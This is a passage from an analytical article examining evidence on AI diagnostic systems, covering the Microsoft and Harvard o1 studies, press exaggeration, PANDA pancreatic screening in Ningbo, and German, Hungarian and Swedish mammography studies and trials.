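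That is still a large lead, on cases much closer to ordinary hospital work. But a sample of admissions leaves out the people whom emergency doctors examined and sent home, who are the most likely to show whether a system diagnoses serious illness where there is none.

The doctors were also generalists working alone. According to 박, TechCrunch pointed out that hospitals normally give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. Nori and colleagues had themselves asked whether AI should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team.

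Adding specialists fairly would be awkward, because giving a case of rare blood disease to a blood specialist reveals part of the answer. A better test might let a generalist refer the patient to any specialist and add the fee to the bill, as the game already does with tests. The present results support the narrower claim that the system beats a lone generalist on difficult cases. This is useful to know for a patient in a remote area who can see only a generalist.

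News coverage of the second version varied on this point. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) specified that the doctors were general physicians and the cases "highly unusual". The headline of Revell's Fox Business article, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026), also specified generalists, but its browser-tab title said only "doctors". The Korean report's subheading gave the AI's advantage as 3.7 times "in rare diseases and emergencies", but the article gives 1.7 times for emergencies.

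### Six experiments with o1

The other widely reported contest came from researchers at Harvard, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and other institutions. They posted a preprint titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), and *Science* published the paper in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. The first five experiments tested OpenAI's o1-preview on written cases. The sixth tested the finished model, o1, on the records of real emergency patients.

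In the first experiment, o1-preview read 143 *New England Journal* conference cases and listed possible diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 78.3% of cases and was first in 52%. On a subset of 101 cases, the model beat doctors from an earlier study.

An answer could get full marks if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere on its list. One patient had a skin infection caused by the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*. The model's answer got five points out of five with the right diagnosis listed third, although its first suggestion, anthrax, might have caused alarm in a hospital.

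The anthrax case comes from a table in the preprint, which lists three cases that o1-preview solved and the older GPT-4 didn't. Brodeur and colleagues also give the totals, so a reader can check the selection. On the 70 cases that both models attempted, o1-preview did better on 17, GPT-4 did better on 5, and they tied on 48. Someone who wanted to show GPT-4 doing better could have picked examples from those five.

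The model might have seen some of these published cases in training. To check, Brodeur and colleagues compared its accuracy on cases from before and after its training data ended. It scored 79.8% on the earlier cases and 73.5% on the later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the percentages imply that there were only 34 later cases, too few to rule out a modest benefit from having seen the earlier ones.

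The next three experiments produced the scores below. Attending physicians are fully qualified senior doctors.

| What the experiment measured | Cases | o1-preview | Doctors | Significant difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect scores for explaining the reasoning | 20 | 78 of 80 | 28 of 80 (attending physicians) | Yes |
| Share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses named at the start | 18 | 92% (median) | Similar | No |
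| Points for decisions about tests and treatment | 5 | 89% (median) | 34% (median) | Yes |
| Points for diagnosis on unpublished cases | 6 | 97% (median) | 74% (median) | No (p = 0.055) |

The first two rows come from the same set of virtual patients. "Cannot-miss" diagnoses are dangerous conditions a doctor should consider even when they are unlikely. The model named most of them, but not significantly more than attending physicians, doctors in training or GPT-4. With at most 18 answers per group, the experiment could have missed a real difference in either direction, so it doesn't show that the model and the doctors are equally safe.

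The fifth experiment asked for probabilities. In one example, the true chance of breast cancer after a positive test was 3–9%. According to the preprint, o1-preview said 2.8%, while the typical clinician said 50%, the mistake that Hefter and colleagues found among physicians. In another example, the true chance of a urinary tract infection after a positive test was at most 8.3%. The typical clinician said 80%, and the model did worse, at 90%.

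The preprint nevertheless reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". The version published in *Science* no longer has the word "superhuman" in its title or abstract, and its discussion acknowledges that the model didn't reliably outperform older models on cannot-miss diagnoses or the six unpublished cases. But the abstract still says that the model outperformed doctors in all experiments, which is too strong because two of the comparisons with doctors were not statistically significant.

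The most quoted figures were the 89% and 34% for decisions about tests and treatment. Allen Li argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the marking scheme rewarded long answers. One question about unexplained weight loss offered 19 points across 22 items and deducted none for unnecessary tests. A model that lists everything will score well on such a question, even if ordering it all would worry the patient and waste a lot of money.

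Li also objects that five of the six experiments took the doctors' scores from earlier publications, with different graders. Both criticisms are fair, but the first hardly applies to the emergency experiment, where everyone could name at most five diagnoses. Li misdescribes that experiment in the model's favour, writing that the model listed the right diagnosis first 67.1% of the time. That figure is how often the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, appeared anywhere on the model's list.

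### Seventy-six emergency patients

For the sixth experiment, Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected 80 patients who had come to Beth Israel Deaconess's emergency department during a two-week period and been admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The final analysis covers 76 of them. This is the best evidence in the paper because the patients were chosen at random rather than for being interesting, but the sample leaves out everyone the department sent home.

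The team took the text of each patient's record at three points: triage, when a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor; the emergency doctor's assessment; and admission. The AI and two internists (doctors who treat adults' general illnesses) read the same text and listed up to five diagnoses. Two other internists, who co-wrote the study, decided the right answer from the whole record, including later visits, and graded the lists.

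Authors who grade the answers in their own study could favour the side they expect to win, so the team hid where each list of diagnoses came from. Software extracted the diagnoses, spelled out abbreviations and put every list in the same format. An emergency doctor checked 100 of the converted lists against the originals and found one error.

The graders also guessed whether each list came from a person or an AI. One answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of lists and the other for 94.4%. The first grader identified 15.2% correctly. If that is a share of all lists, this grader was right about nine times in ten when willing to guess. The disguise was therefore imperfect, but it seems to have worked for most lists even with this grader.

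The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. A list is a success if it contains the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | First internist | Second internist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | 51 of 76 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

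The AI's lead over the first internist shrank from 9 patients at triage to 2 at admission. Its lead over the second was 13 at triage, 15 at the next stage and 9 at admission. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two stages. At admission, the two internists differed by 7 patients, more than the AI differed from the better one. With only two doctors, the size of the AI's lead depends heavily on which doctors it was compared with.

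The gap may be narrower at admission for several reasons. A language model may be especially good at suggesting diseases when there is little information. The admission notes also contained the treating doctors' assessment and plan, so everyone could read what those doctors thought was wrong. Or the internists may have done better because admission is the stage they know best.

These totals don't show how often a doctor was right and the AI wrong. At triage, the first internist could have caught between 0 and 25 diagnoses that the AI missed, depending on how much their successes overlapped. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield complained in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the paper doesn't analyse where, or for which patients, the model fails. Such an analysis would be difficult with 76 patients, but a hospital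 would want one before using the system.

### The lupus patient and the wrong doctors

NPR's story about the study, carried by WRVO as *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026), opens with a showcase example. A patient with a blood clot in the lungs improves and then gets worse, and the medical team suspects that the medication isn't working. The AI identifies the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, as a possible cause of the symptoms, which proves correct.

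Readers soon learn that this is a scenario for the near future. The lupus patient was real, but the AI read the records only after the hospital had treated the patient. The article doesn't mention whether the two internists also thought of lupus. It also omits the number of patients and all of the percentages, which would have shown that the AI missed the diagnosis in a third of the cases at triage.

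NPR's original headline said that the AI had done better than emergency room (ER) doctors, but no emergency doctors took part. NPR corrected the headline on 1 May 2026, the day after publication, with a note that the study had compared the AI with internal medicine doctors. The Public's Radio, another station, still has the old wording in the web address of its copy, *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors*. The photo caption in the corrected version also still says that researchers tested the AI against ER doctors.

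Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gave the triage scores as 67% for the AI and 55% for "physicians". This left out the internist who scored 50%, which made the AI's lead look smaller. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for clinicians, advised treating such models as an aid until researchers had tested them in prospective studies.

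Some of the exaggeration began in the press release, before journalists wrote about the study. Its first sentence said the AI had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions", which Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey told the Science Media Centre was too optimistic. The model had offered second opinions on paper and hadn't managed any patients.

### An emergency doctor's objections

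The day after the study appeared, Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, published *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* in her newsletter, You Can Know Things. She thought the study was interesting and worth publishing, but had three objections to the headlines.

Her first objection was that the study tested the wrong specialists. Emergency doctors have far more practice than internists at listing possible diagnoses from very little information. She pointed out that the internists did worse than the AI at the two stages where emergency doctors usually take the lead, and about as well as the AI at admission, where internists usually do. This fits her argument, but the internists may also have caught up because more information was available by admission. Since the study didn't test emergency doctors, we don't know whether they would have beaten the AI.

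Panthagani also objects to the task. When she first sees a patient, she mainly wants to find out whether they have something that could kill them. If she could list only five causes of chest pain, she would favour rarer, deadly ones such as a heart attack over heartburn. Her list might score badly in this experiment because it omitted the harmless condition the patient turned out to have. She would rather know how often the AI misses deadly diagnoses.

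This description of what a second opinion is for seems too narrow, but it identifies a real gap in the evidence. The cannot-miss comparison is the paper's closest match to the measure she wants, and it used virtual patients from a teaching course. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* found that none of the earlier benchmarks it reviewed reported missed time-critical diagnoses separately.

Her third objection was that the AI depended on the emergency team's work. Nurses and doctors had questioned and examined the patients, chosen the tests and written the notes. The internists in the contest had the same notes, so this didn't give the AI an unfair advantage. But the experiment is little evidence of how the AI would do with a patient and no notes, and the internists couldn't learn anything by looking at the patient.

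Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge limits to their emergency experiment. They call it a proof of concept, ask for prospective trials, and write that emergency decisions often centre more on urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next than on accurate diagnosis. Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, told NPR that his big conclusion was that the AI worked with "messy real-world data". He doubted that it would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. Arjun Manrai, another senior author, said that none of the team thought the findings supported replacing doctors, "despite what some companies are likely to say".

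### Older models and newer ones

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 that December, so both were well over a year old when *Science* published the results. Brodeur and colleagues note that newer models had already replaced them and expect the newer models to do at least as well.

The Microsoft contest supports this expectation for difficult written cases. In the 2025 version, without the panel, GPT-4o scored 49.3% and the newer o3 scored 78.6%. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Microsoft tried models from several companies for the 2026 version and got its best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It also attributes much of the improvement to stronger models, with the panel adding to it. Begeek's *DxO : l’IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026)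 reports that the panel's benefit was limited on emergency cases.

Newer models do better at some parts of the job than others. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 standardised cases. Grok 4 and other models designed for reasoning scored highest, but the models were consistently weakest at listing the possible diagnoses and better at naming the final one. In the Boston experiment, the AI had its clearest leads over the doctors early on. The two findings are compatible, because everyone in that experiment did worse with less information, and the doctors' scores fell further than the AI's.

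Microsoft has arranged to test MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital whose records Brodeur and colleagues used. Begeek reports that the study will compare the system's recommendations with those of the hospital's doctors.

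## Hospitals that counted every alert

Hospitals that already use AI on their patients' scans can count what happened each time the software raised an alert, which tests on written cases and archived images can't do. A few have published these counts, including hospitals and clinics that newspapers had made famous with stories of cancers that doctors missed.

### PANDA in Ningbo

Qiu Sijun, a 57-year-old retired bricklayer, had no symptoms when he went for a routine diabetes check-up in the eastern Chinese city of Ningbo. Three days later, he got a call from a doctor he had never met, Zhu Kelei. The AI system PANDA had flagged his CT scan. Qiu had early-stage pancreatic cancer, and Zhu removed the tumour. Wang told Qiu's story for the *New York Times* in *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*.

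Only about 10% of people with pancreatic cancer survive for five years, largely because doctors usually find it late. Radiologists struggle to see the tumours on CT scans taken without contrast dye. Alibaba's Damo Academy, which also developed the liver system in Xinhua's headline, built PANDA to find them on those scans. The Ningbo hospital runs PANDA on scans that doctors have already ordered for other reasons.

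Wang's article also gives the hospital's counts. PANDA had analysed more than 180,000 scans since November 2024 and raised alerts on about 1,400. Doctors reviewed these and decided that about 300 needed follow-up. PANDA had helped them find about 24 cancers, 14 of them at an early stage. That is about one cancer for every 7,500 scans, 58 alerts, or 12 to 13 follow-ups.

These numbers fill only part of the eight-cell table. The article doesn't report how many cancers PANDA missed. To find out, the hospital would have to follow the patients who had the other 178,600 scans.

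It's also unclear how many of the 24 cancers the doctors would have found anyway. Twenty of the patients had the most common and deadliest type, and according to Zhu, all twenty had come to the hospital with complaints such as bloating or nausea. Several of their scans had not concerned doctors until PANDA flagged them, which suggests that doctors were already concerned about some of the others.

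The article doesn't describe what happened to the people doctors called back who didn't have cancer. There were at most about 276 of them, and probably fewer, because the hospital didn't have enough staff to contact everyone. Some may have had another condition that needed treatment.

Zhu thinks "you can 100% say AI saved their lives". This may be true of many of the 14 patients with early tumours, but is less convincing for the other ten or so. Ajit Goenka, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic, worries that hundreds of people "faced the terror of a potential pancreatic cancer diagnosis" and had expensive, invasive tests for nothing. Both could be right. Twelve follow-ups per cancer may be worthwhile for such a deadly disease if most are just a second scan, but not if many are biopsies.

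### The developers' forecast

PANDA's developers aimed for 99.9% specificity because pancreatic cancer is rare, as 陈 (2026) explains in *阿里达摩院医疗 AI，十年拼出一张图*. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a system with 99% specificity raises about 100 false alarms for every cancer present, which they considered unacceptable. At 99.9%, it raises about ten. In Ningbo, PANDA flagged 78 of every 10,000 scans. Some of these alerts were for real problems other than cancer, such as an inflamed pancreas, but doctors still had to review them all.

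The claim of 99.9% specificity comes from *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2023). The abstract reports this figure for a test on 20,530 consecutive patients. For the first 16,420, PANDA's specificity for pancreatic abnormalities was 99.0% and its sensitivity was 84.6%. The team then improved the system and tested it on the other 4,110, where specificity reached 99.9% after they excluded false alarms caused by other diseases in or near the pancreas.

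The deadliest type of pancreatic cancer was also unusually common among these patients. It affected 44 of the first 16,420, about 20 times the rate among adults in general, and 56% of PANDA's alerts for it were correct. Cao and colleagues forecast that in the general population, only about 10% of even the improved version's alerts would be correct, with 11 correct alerts and 100 false ones per 100,000 people.

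Reports of the same test also give three different counts of what doctors had missed. *DAMO Academy’s AI Breakthrough Makes Pancreatic Cancer Easier to Detect*, on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, reports 31 patients with changes caused by pancreatic cancer. Cao and colleagues list 31 missed abnormalities, but only five were cancers, and most of the others were cysts or pancreatitis. The article by 陈 gives two missed pancreatic cancers, which matches Cao and colleagues' count for the deadliest type.

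One of the best examples in that article is a 75-year-old woman in Shanghai who had a lung scan. The scan didn't show her tumour because it covered only part of the pancreas. PANDA detected that the duct draining the pancreas was wider than normal and estimated her risk of an abnormality at 75%. Doctors found a 1.8-centimetre mass containing one millimetre of cancer. A random guess is very unlikely to produce a success like this, but if the 75% was accurate, one in four patients with the same score has nothing wrong with their pancreas, and the article doesn't mention any of them.

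### Later counts from Ningbo

*AI-Powered Early Screening Brings New Progress in Fighting King of Cancers* (Cui, 2025) gives the same hospital's totals for March 2025, and *AI医生的“全科时代”来了* (夏, 2026) gives the latest totals.

| Date | Scans or people | Alerts | Cancers | Early cancers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | over 30,000 | not given | not given | 7 |
| Around the end of 2025 | over 180,000 | about 1,400 | about 24 | 14 |
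| August 2026 | over 240,000 | not given | 84 | 43 |

Between the last two dates, the number of scans rose by about 60,000 and the number of cancers by 60. That is one cancer per 1,000 scans, compared with one per 7,500 before. The article by 夏 doesn't explain the increase. PANDA may have improved, or the hospital may have started scanning higher-risk people. The new total may also include cancers that doctors already suspected, while the earlier one included only those PANDA had helped find. Without the number of alerts, readers can't tell whether the hospital also called back many more healthy people.

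The same article reports that in a clinical trial in Shanghai, 90% of pancreatic cancer patients in the screened group survived for a year, compared with 49% in the control group. Early surgery may well have saved some of them, but screening can raise the one-year survival rate without saving anyone. Suppose a man's cancer would cause symptoms in January 2027 and kill him that June. If doctors diagnose it from his symptoms, he survives five months after diagnosis. If a scan finds it in January 2026 and treatment makes no difference, he still dies in June 2027, but he counts as a one-year survivor. This distortion is called lead-time bias. A trial can avoid it by comparing deaths among everyone offered screening with deaths among everyone not offered it.

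A larger study should provide some of the missing numbers. FindATrial's *AI-enhanced low-dose CT to screen for pancreatic cancer* describes a plan to run PANDA on scans from 400,000 people aged 50 or over. The main outcomes are the detection rate and the positive predictive value, and don't include the cancers that PANDA misses. DecenTrialz's *Artificial Intelligence-powered Low-Dose Computed Tomography for Screening of Pancreatic Cancer*, which lists the Ningbo hospital as a partner, adds that the researchers will track false positives and unnecessary invasive procedures, which would help to answer Goenka's question.

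### German radiologists and their software

Breast screening in Germany offers fuller counts. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study that followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either radiologist found it suspicious, a group of radiologists met to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

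Two radiologists read each woman's scans, and each could choose to use AI software from the German company Vara. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used it. The software tagged the least suspicious 59% of scans as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert only if the radiologist had finished reading and judged the scan normal. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. The software gave no verdict on the remaining 39%.

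The alert appeared on 2,233 scans. Radiologists accepted it on 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is one cancer for every 11 alerts, or for every 2.7 recalls. Radiologists also recalled 1,905 women whose scans the AI had tagged as normal, and 20 of them, or one in 95, had cancer.

The table arranges these results like the eight cells of the invented programme. The figures in the first row, and those for healthy women in the next two rows, are calculated from the study's totals.

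| Who raised the suspicion | Recalled, cancer found | Recalled, no cancer found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists, with the AI agreeing or giving no verdict | 1,455 | 7,702 |
| AI, after a radiologist had passed the scan | 204 | 337 |
| Radiologists, after the AI had tagged the scan as normal | 20 | 1,885 |
| All recalled women | 1,679 | 9,924 |

The other 249,136 women in the AI group weren't recalled, and nobody knows how many of them had cancer, because the minimum follow-up of 200 days was too short to count most interval cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data from 2011 to 2016 in which the German programme detected about 70–72% of cancers. If that rate still roughly holds, several hundred of these women had a cancer that screening missed. Some of them may be among the 1,156 women whose alerts radiologists rejected. Google's NHS study could count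 such cancers because it had 39 months of follow-up.

The AI's alerts covered the 1.5% of scans most likely to show cancer, while the normal tags covered the 59% least likely to. Anyone looking for cancer in the second group would raise many false alarms for each cancer found, which helps explain why the alerts look far more efficient than the radiologists' recalls of women with normal tags.

If the programme had not recalled women whom the AI tagged as normal, it would have missed the 20 cancers but spared 1,885 women a false alarm. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged scans, the AI group would still have had 16.7% more cancers detected than the control group and 15% fewer recalls. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read.

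False alarms can also discourage women from returning for screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites an analysis of more than 3.5 million screenings in which 77% of women came back after a correct all-clear, compared with 61% after a false alarm that led to an early repeat examination.

The count of 20 cancers may also understate how many the AI missed, because a "normal" tag could make a radiologist less careful. The software also scored the control group's scans, and radiologists who read without it found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that it would have tagged as normal. At that rate, radiologists reading without the software would have found about 36 such cancers in the AI group. The difference could be due to chance, or to radiologists switching to their usual software before submitting the report when they noticed something suspicious. Radiologists also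 recalled a slightly larger share of normal-tagged women in the AI group than in the control group, whereas carelessness would have lowered that share.

### One more cancer per 1,000 women

In PRAIM's main result, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, while recalling about the same share of women. These figures are estimates from a statistical model and differ from the raw counts.

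| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

In the raw counts, the AI group had about 13 more recalls for each extra cancer detected. The adjustment roughly doubled the gain in detected cancers and removed the extra recalls, so the comparison depends heavily on whether it was right.

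Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each scan, and they could see the "normal" tags in their list before choosing. Some read the normal-tagged scans with the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the rest because it had better tools for examining suspicious areas. This moved healthy women into the AI group and women with cancer into the control group. Some radiologists also used the AI much more than others did.

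Eisemann and colleagues discovered this while the study was running and had to change their analysis plan. They tested several methods on simulated data and chose one that gave the right answer. This method gives the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, based on who read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. Also adjusting for age, breast density and other factors made almost no difference. In a placebo version of the analysis, where there should have been no effect, they found almost none.

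The direct count of alerts also supports the result. Radiologists found 204 cancers after an alert, or 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the model's estimate of one extra cancer per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. Most probably would have been, but an alert appeared when one radiologist judged a scan normal, and the other may have flagged it anyway.

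The model estimated a 17.6% increase in cancers found, but this is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.7% to 30.8%. Some of the authors work for Vara, which sells the software, but the team has published its anonymised data and code so outsiders can check the analysis. A randomised trial such as Sweden's MASAI avoids the selection bias that arises when radiologists choose which women are in the AI group.

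### Overdiagnosis

Finding more cancers helps patients only if some of those cancers would have harmed them. Overdiagnosed cancers, which would never have caused symptoms or death, are real cancers rather than false alarms. The harm comes from the diagnosis and from unnecessary treatment, which may include surgery.

Doctors can't usually tell which patients they have overdiagnosed, because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can see what it would have done. Mr Qiu's tumour was rarer and less aggressive than most pancreatic cancers. Removing it may have saved his life, or the tumour may never have harmed him.

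Researchers can estimate overdiagnosis by following whole groups. Suppose AI finds 100 extra cancers in one round of screening. If doctors diagnose about 100 fewer in that group over the following years, the AI found cancers early that would have appeared anyway. If later diagnoses don't fall, many of the extra cancers were probably overdiagnosed.

The concern in PRAIM is ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts. Only some cases become invasive cancer. By the model's estimate, radiologists found 1.4 cases of DCIS per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without it, and this difference accounts for more than half of the overall gain. For invasive cancers, the rates were 5.2 and 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance. Among invasive cancers, the AI group had more of the slowest-growing grade and fewer of the fastest-growing.

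The 204 cancers that followed directly from alerts are more encouraging. Of these, 142 were invasive and 61 were DCIS, so the alerts probably didn't lead mainly to overdiagnosis, though slow-growing invasive cancers can be harmless too. Eisemann and colleagues expect two or three years of follow-up to show whether the extra detections reduce interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening.

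### The Hungarian clinics

In March 2023, the *New York Times* published a story about AI in Hungarian breast clinics, which *The Irish Times* also ran as *Using AI to detect breast cancer that doctors miss* (2023). It opens with the radiologist Éva Ambrózay looking at a mammogram that two radiologists had cleared and AI software had flagged. "This is something," she said, and ordered a biopsy. The article appeared before the biopsy, so readers don't find out whether the AI was right.

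The article also describes a test by László Tabár, a leading teacher of mammography. He tried the software, made by the British company Kheiron, on several of the hardest cases of his career, in which radiologists had missed a developing cancer. The software found all of the cancers. Because the test used only cases that radiologists had missed, their score had to be zero, as in the studies of interval cancers. Tabár said he had no financial ties to Kheiron at the time but had since received a fee for advice.

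At five clinics in one chain, staff documented 22 cancers that the AI found and radiologists missed. The article also reports that the technology raised the detection rate at a Hungarian clinic by 13%, but not how many healthy women the clinics recalled because of the AI.

Eight months later, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) reported that number for four of the chain's sites in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*. Ambrózay and one of Kheiron's founders co-wrote the paper. Two radiologists read each scan without AI. If they cleared a woman but the AI flagged her, another radiologist looked at the marked areas and decided whether to recall her.

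| Phase | Women | AI flags reviewed | Extra recalls | Extra cancers | Increase in cancers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First pilot, one site | 3,746 | 396 | 6 | 6 | 13% |
| Extended pilot, four sites | 9,112 | 1,024 | 22 | 13 | 10% |
| Routine use, four sites | 15,953 | 1,186 | 48 | 11 | 5% |

The extended pilot includes the women from the first, so the totals are 24 extra cancers found and 70 extra recalls among 25,065 women. About two healthy women were recalled for each extra cancer found, which many people would consider a good tradeoff.

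The 13% figure comes from the smallest phase and is based on six cancers. Imperial College London's *New AI tool detects up to 13% more breast cancers* used it in the headline, although the increase in routine use was 5%. Part of the drop was deliberate, because the clinics had raised the alert threshold to reduce the radiologists' workload. An even higher threshold might have suited them better. In a simulation covering the extended pilot and routine use, the higher threshold cut the number of flags to review from 2,210 to 731 and still found 21 of the 24 cancers.

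Ng and colleagues also report that 83.3% of the extra cancers were invasive, or 15 of the 18 whose type they knew. The records for the other six were incomplete, so the share of all 24 could be from 63% to 88%.

Follow-up lasted only two to nine months, so the study can't show how many cancers both the radiologists and the AI missed. It also counts only what the AI added after two radiologists had cleared a scan. The radiologists found 364 cancers without the AI, and the study doesn't show how many of those the AI would have missed.

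The counts from the three countries show how much the number of false alarms depends on where in the process someone counts them.

| Place | AI alerts that doctors reviewed | People selected for follow-up | Cancers | Alerts per cancer | Follow-ups per cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ningbo | about 1,400 | about 300 | about 24 | 58 | 12–13 |
| Germany | 2,233 | 541 | 204 | 11 | 2.7 |
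| Hungary | 2,210 | 70 | 24 | 92 | 2.9 |

The Hungarian clinics had eight times as many alerts per cancer as the German ones, but almost the same number of recalls, because a radiologist dismissed 97% of the alerts. Patients never heard about the dismissed alerts, but someone had to spend time on them. Ningbo's figures are higher partly because pancreatic cancer is rare. They would probably be higher still if the hospital, like the breast clinics, had counted only cancers that a doctor had already passed over.

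### Older detection software

Radiologists had reason to be cautious about these systems. From the late 1990s, many American hospitals bought computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which marked suspicious spots on mammograms and had done well in experiments. In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues compared American screening centres before and after they adopted CAD and found that it made their readings less accurate overall. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared radiologists' readings of mammograms with and without CAD and found no improvement. Ng and colleagues summarise the experience as more recalls, biopsies and reading time, without better cancer detection.

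Laboratory tests often use case sets enriched with cancers, which may partly explain the disappointment. In ordinary screening, almost all of the software's marks are wrong. A radiologist who gets used to dismissing them may also dismiss the correct ones, while one who takes every mark seriously will recall many more healthy women.

CAD must still have produced some true success stories, which a hospital could have published while its overall results were getting worse.

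Modern systems learn from millions of images and are much better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The German software also interrupted radiologists far less often than a program that marks spots on most scans. Lehman herself was open to the newer technology, telling the *New York Times* in 2023, "We are not irrelevant, but there are tasks that are better done with computers."

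## Randomised trials of AI with doctors and patients

Radiologists in the German study by Eisemann and colleagues chose which scans to read with AI, and the main result depended on a statistical correction for their choices. A randomised trial removes that choice by having a computer assign patients, doctors or whole clinics at random to use the AI or carry on as usual. The researchers then count what happens to everyone. Large groups will be similar in age, health and the skill of their doctors, and even in ways nobody recorded. Any later difference between them should come from the AI or from chance, and researchers can calculate how big a difference chance would usually produce.

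Nobody hand-picks the cases in a randomised trial, and the results count both groups' misses and false alarms as well as their successes. The control group also shows how many diagnoses doctors would have made without the AI, which a single story cannot show. A trial may show that AI led to 50 more diagnoses, but not which 50 people doctors would otherwise have missed.

### MASAI

Sweden's MASAI trial tested AI in a national breast screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives its full results. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

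In the other group, the Transpara software first scored each mammogram. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do, which implies that about one scan in eight went to a second reader.

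| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, and each group had roughly 800 false alarms. The AI therefore seems to have helped radiologists tell cancer from healthy tissue, and the extra cancers probably didn't come from a lower threshold for recalling women.

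At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial tested radiologists using AI rather than AI alone. Jessie Gommers, the first author, said the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI" in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

The gain in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Random allocation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, some may be overdiagnosed, and some of the gap may be chance. All of them count as detected cancers when sensitivity is calculated, so the AI group's sensitivity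 would still have been 78% if it had had as many interval cancers as the control group (93).

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, points out that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. The finding is encouraging, but as in the German study, the women's next screenings will be better evidence.

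### Non-inferiority and "12% fewer"

A trial's primary outcome is the main result that its researchers commit to testing before they see the data. In MASAI this was the rate of interval cancers. AI saves radiologists' time, so a screening service might want it even if it only matched two radiologists on this rate. The researchers therefore designed a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether any disadvantage of a new method is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. MASAI's margin was 20%, or about 19 extra interval cancers in a group of this size.

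The rate of interval cancers in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The data are therefore compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AI-supported screening narrowly passed the test because 18% is below the 20% margin. But the range includes no difference, so MASAI did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

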